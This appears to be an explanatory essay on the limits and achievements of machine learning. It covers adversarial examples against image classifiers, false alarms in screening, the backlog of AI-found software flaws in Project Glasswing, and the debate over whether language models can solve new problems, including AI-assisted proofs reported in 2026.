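### Changes too small to see

Someone who wants to mislead a network can exploit its features more directly. In the simplest case, a network's score for "panda" is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image. An attacker changes each number by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that every change lowers the score:

$$\text{change in score} = -\,\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

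A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.007 and every weight has a size of 0.01, the score falls by about 10.5, which is easily enough to change the answer. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.03. Real networks aren't simple sums, but an attacker who has the weights can calculate the slope for each pixel just as training does for each weight.

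Researchers call such an image an *adversarial example*. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published the best-known one in 2014. A network labelled a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after an invisible change to the image. Training on altered images makes networks more robust, but usually makes them somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

The weakness may be partly a side effect of finding patterns that people can't see. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a network misclassified them, then labelled each image with the network's wrong answer. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained only on these images classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the invisible changes must have contained patterns that do occur with each kind of object. It may therefore be hard to build a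 system that is superhuman at finding such patterns but isn't easy for people to fool.

### When false alarms outnumber discoveries

Even without tricks or shortcuts, a very accurate system can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose doctors use one to screen a million people for a disease that 1 in 1,000 of them has. The system detects 99% of the sick (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of the healthy (its specificity).

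| | Have the disease | Don't have it |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| System raises an alarm | 990 | 9,990 |
| System raises no alarm | 10 | 989,010 |

Only 990 of the 10,980 alarms, or 9%, are real. To make half of them real, the system would have to clear about 99.9% of healthy people, which means making a tenth as many false alarms. If a second test of the same quality made errors independent of the first test's, it would confirm about 980 of the sick people and wrongly flag only about 100 of the healthy ones. Another copy of the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes.

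Breast screening has similar odds. In the AI group of the Swedish trial, for every 1,000 women screened, about 15 without cancer were called back, along with 6.4 who had it. Radiologists can check that many with further tests. The work of checking grows as the dataset gets larger and the thing the system looks for gets rarer.

### More flaws than anyone can check

Software security has reached that point. Since April 2026 Anthropic has run Project Glasswing, which uses its strongest models to find security flaws in important software. Its public count for open-source programs, as of November 2, comes from Anthropic (2026):

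| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The firms confirmed that 94.2% of the findings they reviewed were real. But they had reviewed only a sixth of the total, and Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without outside review.

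A confirmed flaw also isn't always worth a maintainer's time. The 94.2% includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). In another comparison, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

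The security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that this figure covers flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 includes every flaw maintainers have released a fix for. It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and so has an interest in the subject. By either count, reports far outnumber fixes. Some of the gap exists because fixes take time to write and release, but VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports nearly 12,000 new findings since September and only 15 more marked as fixed.

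In October Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request findings and sort through the results themselves. This bypasses the company's own queue but leaves the checking to maintainers, who are often volunteers. KIberblick runs a much smaller AI search and checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them.

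## Whether pattern matching extends to new problems

A system can find a pattern in a billion examples and still fail on a problem unlike any of them. Critics say this is the basic limit of language models, because they only match patterns and so must fail on anything really new. Cory Doctorow and other writers on the political left describe a language model as a program that guesses words, according to Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*.

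"Pattern matching" in its narrowest sense means recalling a nearly identical case. For example, "Uryyb" is "Hello" with each letter moved 13 places in the alphabet. This cipher is popular online, so a model may have seen that pair many times and could decode the word without knowing how the cipher works.

Pattern matching can also mean interpolation, or estimating values between known cases. A model trained on flats of 80 square metres that sold for 200,000 euros and flats of 120 square metres that sold for 300,000 can price one of 100 square metres at 250,000. It may be badly wrong about a flat of 1,000 square metres, which is far outside the range of the examples.

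In the widest sense, pattern matching means combining learned procedures in a new way. For example, "byyrU" is "Hello" encoded with the ROT13 cipher and then written backwards. A model that can reverse words and decode ROT13 can solve it by doing one after the other, even if it has never seen the two together. With 100 procedures, there are 100 billion billion possible chains of ten steps, so hardly any of them can occur in the training text.

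### The critics' argument

Put as a series of premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers train a language model to predict text, so it learns the statistics of that text.
2. A system that has learned only statistics can recall known cases or interpolate between them.
3. A new problem is neither close to a known case nor between known cases.
4. Language models therefore can't solve new problems, and when one seems to, its training text must have contained something very similar.

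Pretraining mostly teaches a model the statistics of text, although later training also rewards right answers. Learning these statistics doesn't necessarily limit the model to recall and interpolation. Text includes worked calculations, and the most reliable way to predict the last line of a calculation is to do the calculation, so training can push a network towards learning the procedure. But the network may learn a shortcut instead, as the pneumonia detector did with hospital markers.

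A problem can be new as a whole even when every step of its solution is familiar. For example, a system may never have seen the string "byyrU", but it can decode it with two familiar steps. Shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet (ROT13) gives "olleH", and reversing that gives "Hello".

The conclusion can still be tested. If it is right, models should do worse when a familiar task takes an unusual form, and they should be unable to solve problems that nobody has solved. Tests on models from 2023 to 2025 largely confirmed the first prediction, but the second proved wrong in 2026.

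### Unlikely answers and altered questions

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) predicted that the probability of the right answer would affect a model's accuracy even in tasks where that probability shouldn't matter. One such task is decoding a simple cipher, because the same steps work for any message. Yet *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

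Bayes' rule shows how this can happen:

$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{code}) \propto p(\text{code}\mid\text{answer}) \times p(\text{answer})$$

For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other, so how likely the answer is as a piece of English makes no difference. Suppose the decoder is a little unsure, and gives the correct answer a factor of 0.9 and a similar-looking wrong answer 0.01. If the wrong answer is a fluent sentence 1,000 times as common as the correct one, the products for the correct and wrong answers are in the ratio 0.9 to 10, and the model gives the wrong answer a probability of about 92%.

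McCoy's team also found that GPT-4 was better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is common on the internet, while hardly anyone uses the second.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a study from Apple, turned school word problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. Most models' scores fell, although GPT-4o, then one of the strongest, lost hardly anything. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered scores more, by up to 65%. A problem of this kind might say that a baker makes 40 rolls on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, five of them smaller than the rest, and ask for the total. A model that answers 65 instead of 70 has presumably learned to use every number in a school problem.

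The models in both studies are now long out of date. In 2024 McCoy's team tested o1, an early reasoning model, and found that it did much better but was still more accurate when the answer was likely text. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra could solve the 1809 cipher, a far harder task. The solution was ordinary French, though, so this success doesn't show whether accuracy still depends on how likely the answer is.

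Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that every AI system struggled with simple word problems five years earlier. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year. A model regularly misled by irrelevant clauses could hardly have done that, but the Olympiad doesn't measure how often such clauses still mislead models in everyday questions.

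### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Researchers can make a problem unfamiliar by changing its wording or by making it bigger while keeping the rules the same. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, uses the second method on four puzzles. One is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With $N$ discs, the shortest solution takes $2^N - 1$ moves.

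The team compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and wrote less. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Giving a model the solution method in the prompt didn't help. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. The team concluded that the models had a fundamental limit, which reasoning only postponed.

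*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by Claude Opus according to its acknowledgments, replied that the test didn't separate the ability to reason from the ability to write out a long answer. The models had to write out every move, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write at most 64,000 tokens. The table assumes about 10 tokens per move. Its last column gives the chance of a flawless solution if the model gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

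| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,000 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 41,000 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 330,000 | practically zero |

The output limit makes the 15-disc puzzle impossible, but the models were already failing at about ten discs, where the full list of moves fits easily within the limit. Small slips may explain part of that, since ten discs take 1,023 moves and an error rate of one move in a thousand would spoil most attempts. A person who understood the puzzle would probably also slip when writing out that many moves.

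The reply's best point was that the Apple team had counted it as an error when models failed to solve impossible versions of another puzzle. In this puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom. It has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people.

However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, although it could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31. Neither impossible puzzles nor output limits can explain this failure. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples of the river puzzle with more than two pairs. The reply points out that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because the Tower of Hanoi can be solved by following a fixed rule, while the river puzzle requires search. The experiment doesn't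 distinguish between these two explanations.

The models solved the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs when asked for a program instead of a list of moves. However, they could have recalled the program, because it is a standard textbook exercise. GPT-6 Astra's programs for ARC-AGI-3 games are better evidence that a model can solve new problems, because it had to discover the rules before it could write them down.

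### Problems without a known answer

If a mathematical problem is really open, an AI system can't solve it by recalling a published solution. In October 2025 OpenAI celebrated GPT-5's solutions to ten problems posed by Paul Erdős. As Internazionale's *L’ipotesi di Riemann e le ia per la matematica* (2026) recounts, the solutions were already in the literature, but the person who kept the list of open problems hadn't known about them. GPT-5's work was useful, but it consisted of recalling or finding existing solutions.

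In May 2026, however, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

An AI company that picks its own problems can pick easy ones, so a fair count of solved problems has to start from a list that someone else made for another purpose. *Q* (2026), an August note on how much discovery has sped up, uses older lists such as Hilbert's and calls this a crude measure because results are so hard to value. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December, which is more than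 in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined and compares with a previous single-year record of four.

Counterexamples, where a single case is enough to settle the question, made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share in OpenAI's October release, 78 out of 372. Some people had suspected that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, but most of the results had to establish something about infinitely many cases, which can't be done by listing examples.

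### An operator that leaves nothing in place

Claude settled the invariant subspace problem on December 2. If a rule stretches a flat sheet to twice its width and three times its height, a point on the horizontal line through the centre moves but stays on that line. Mathematicians call such a line an *invariant subspace*.

In a space with finitely many dimensions (and at least two), every linear rule has a nontrivial invariant subspace, as long as the coordinates may be complex numbers. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that this lets mathematicians break a complicated rule into simpler pieces. For decades nobody knew whether the same holds in *Hilbert space*, which has infinitely many dimensions. A point in it is an endless list of numbers whose squares add up to a finite total.

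A rule called the shift moves every number one place to the right and puts a zero in front:

$$(x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots) \to (0, x_1, x_2, \dots)$$

The shift has no invariant line, but it has a larger invariant subspace. The lists that begin with zero form one, because they still begin with zero after the shift. The question was whether every such rule, or operator, has an invariant subspace. The subspace has to be *closed*, meaning that it includes every point its members get arbitrarily close to, and it can't be the whole space or just the zero point.

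Claude constructed an operator $T$ that has no such part. For any nonzero list $x$, we can get as close as we like to every list in the space by adding up multiples of $x$, $Tx$, $T^2x$ and so on.

The construction starts with blocks that are *nilpotent*, which means that applying them repeatedly eventually gives zero, as Chip's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) describes. A shift on lists of three numbers does this:

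$$(a,b,c) \to (0,a,b) \to (0,0,a) \to (0,0,0)$$

On its own, this block has invariant subspaces, such as the lists of the form $(0,0,c)$. Claude's method joins ever larger blocks with small disturbances. In the limit, this produces an operator with no closed invariant subspaces except $\{0\}$ and the whole space.

The proof is 3,753 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that the proof passed three separate checking programs and that the statement they checked is the original question, not an easier one.

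Claude can't have recalled this answer. If anything, the literature supported the wrong one, since two mathematicians posted papers in 2023 arguing that every operator on Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. One of them was Per Enflo, who in the 1980s had built an operator without such a subspace, but on a Banach space, a more general kind of space where distances need not come with angles. Charles Read built another. Claude's result continues this line of work and goes beyond it by covering Hilbert space.

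### New proofs from known methods

In mathematics, a result can be new even if every method in its proof is old. The most striking case in the October release concerned a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had not expected anyone to prove without proving the full hypothesis. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's paper introduces one new tool but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

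The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own tricks in the solutions to two of OpenAI's problems, which he wrote were extremely different from each other. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer calls the solutions deeply creative, and also notes that mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks each, which they reuse. A definition of solving a new problem that excludes combining known methods would also exclude most human proofs.

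These results contradict the claim that language models can only recall and interpolate. A narrower objection remains, that the models may lack the truly new ideas behind the greatest advances. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* reports that Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind has put this as "LLMs can't jump". There is some evidence against this too. A week after the result on unit distances, human researchers adapted its central technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians could do new things with the ideas in the October papers once they understood them. But a technique that others can use is still less than a new branch of mathematics, and it may take decades to tell which ideas lead to one.

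### What checking and search contribute

Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the solutions, as it can in programming. Developers can reward only correct solutions during training, and the trained system can make many attempts and discard the failures.

In July 2026 Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that was short enough for a post on X, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*. The conjecture says that if a polynomial formula for moving points around never flattens or folds space locally, in a precise sense, then another polynomial formula reverses it. Anyone who can do the algebra can check the counterexample, which disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions and leaves the two-dimensional version open.

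Search alone can't explain the results, because there are far too many possibilities to try. One problem in Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, a set of unsolved questions with a checking program for each, is to fill a table of 668 rows and 668 columns with 1 and −1 so that every two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can check all 222,778 pairs of rows in moments, but the number of possible tables has more than 134,000 digits. A model therefore has to pick out promising attempts, which it learned to do from patterns in earlier mathematics.

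Most of the October results also did not take enormous effort. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that each of these needed the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, perhaps $100 to $1,000.

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved 9% of them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that the company hasn't said which ones the model failed on. A list of those failures would be the best available test of what remains of the critics' case. If they were mostly problems with little related work, the model probably depends heavily on similar examples.

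### When nobody can mark the answer

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI has made rapid progress on tasks with easily verified answers. They see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones, where people have to judge the quality of the work. They therefore doubt forecasts that rely on tests with checkable answers to predict explosive progress.

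Their main evidence comes from CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long, messy tasks. Agents running on frontier models did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, and expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers. Leading AI conferences reject about three-quarters of submissions, so a rejection alone wouldn't mean much, but the wording suggests that these papers weren't close to being accepted.

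Others hold similar views. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that progress on tasks whose answers a computer can grade doesn't carry over to tasks that need real-world experiments, according to Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026). In Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, a mathematician with 45 years' experience offers the untested judgement that AI would not have asked the questions that led to compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets MRI machines build an image from far fewer measurements.

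One forecast does support them. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel recalls asking Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win Olympiad gold could do anything a person can. Sanderson correctly expected a gold medal to be one more benchmark.

There is clearly a gap, but there is little evidence that it is growing. To show growth, someone would have to measure performance on both kinds of task at least twice. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their findings on AI research as early evidence from two case studies. The findings were published in August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out, and the team plans to repeat the tests with newer models.

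Checkability is also only part of the explanation. The board game in EBR-bench has an exact score, yet for months models hardly improved at it with practice. Conversely, a model's proofs impressed Sauer, although nobody had trained it on his opinion of what is creative. Daniel Litt, a well-known sceptic about AI in mathematics, wrote that models can't yet do certain kinds of high-quality research but probably will soon.

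The Riemann proof contains both kinds of task. Its first version passed every check, though Alpöge admitted that its 17 million lines of Lean were full of junk. Five days later Anthropic researchers and Claude had cut it to about 76,000 lines. But Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, one of the mathematicians most active in Lean, said that nobody yet knew why the theorem was true. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo is writing a guide to the proof. The November draft is 265 pages long, but a central part of the argument still exists only as code. Three mathematicians have started a project on Terence Tao's blog to rewrite the proof so that a person can understand it, but no program can check whether they have succeeded.
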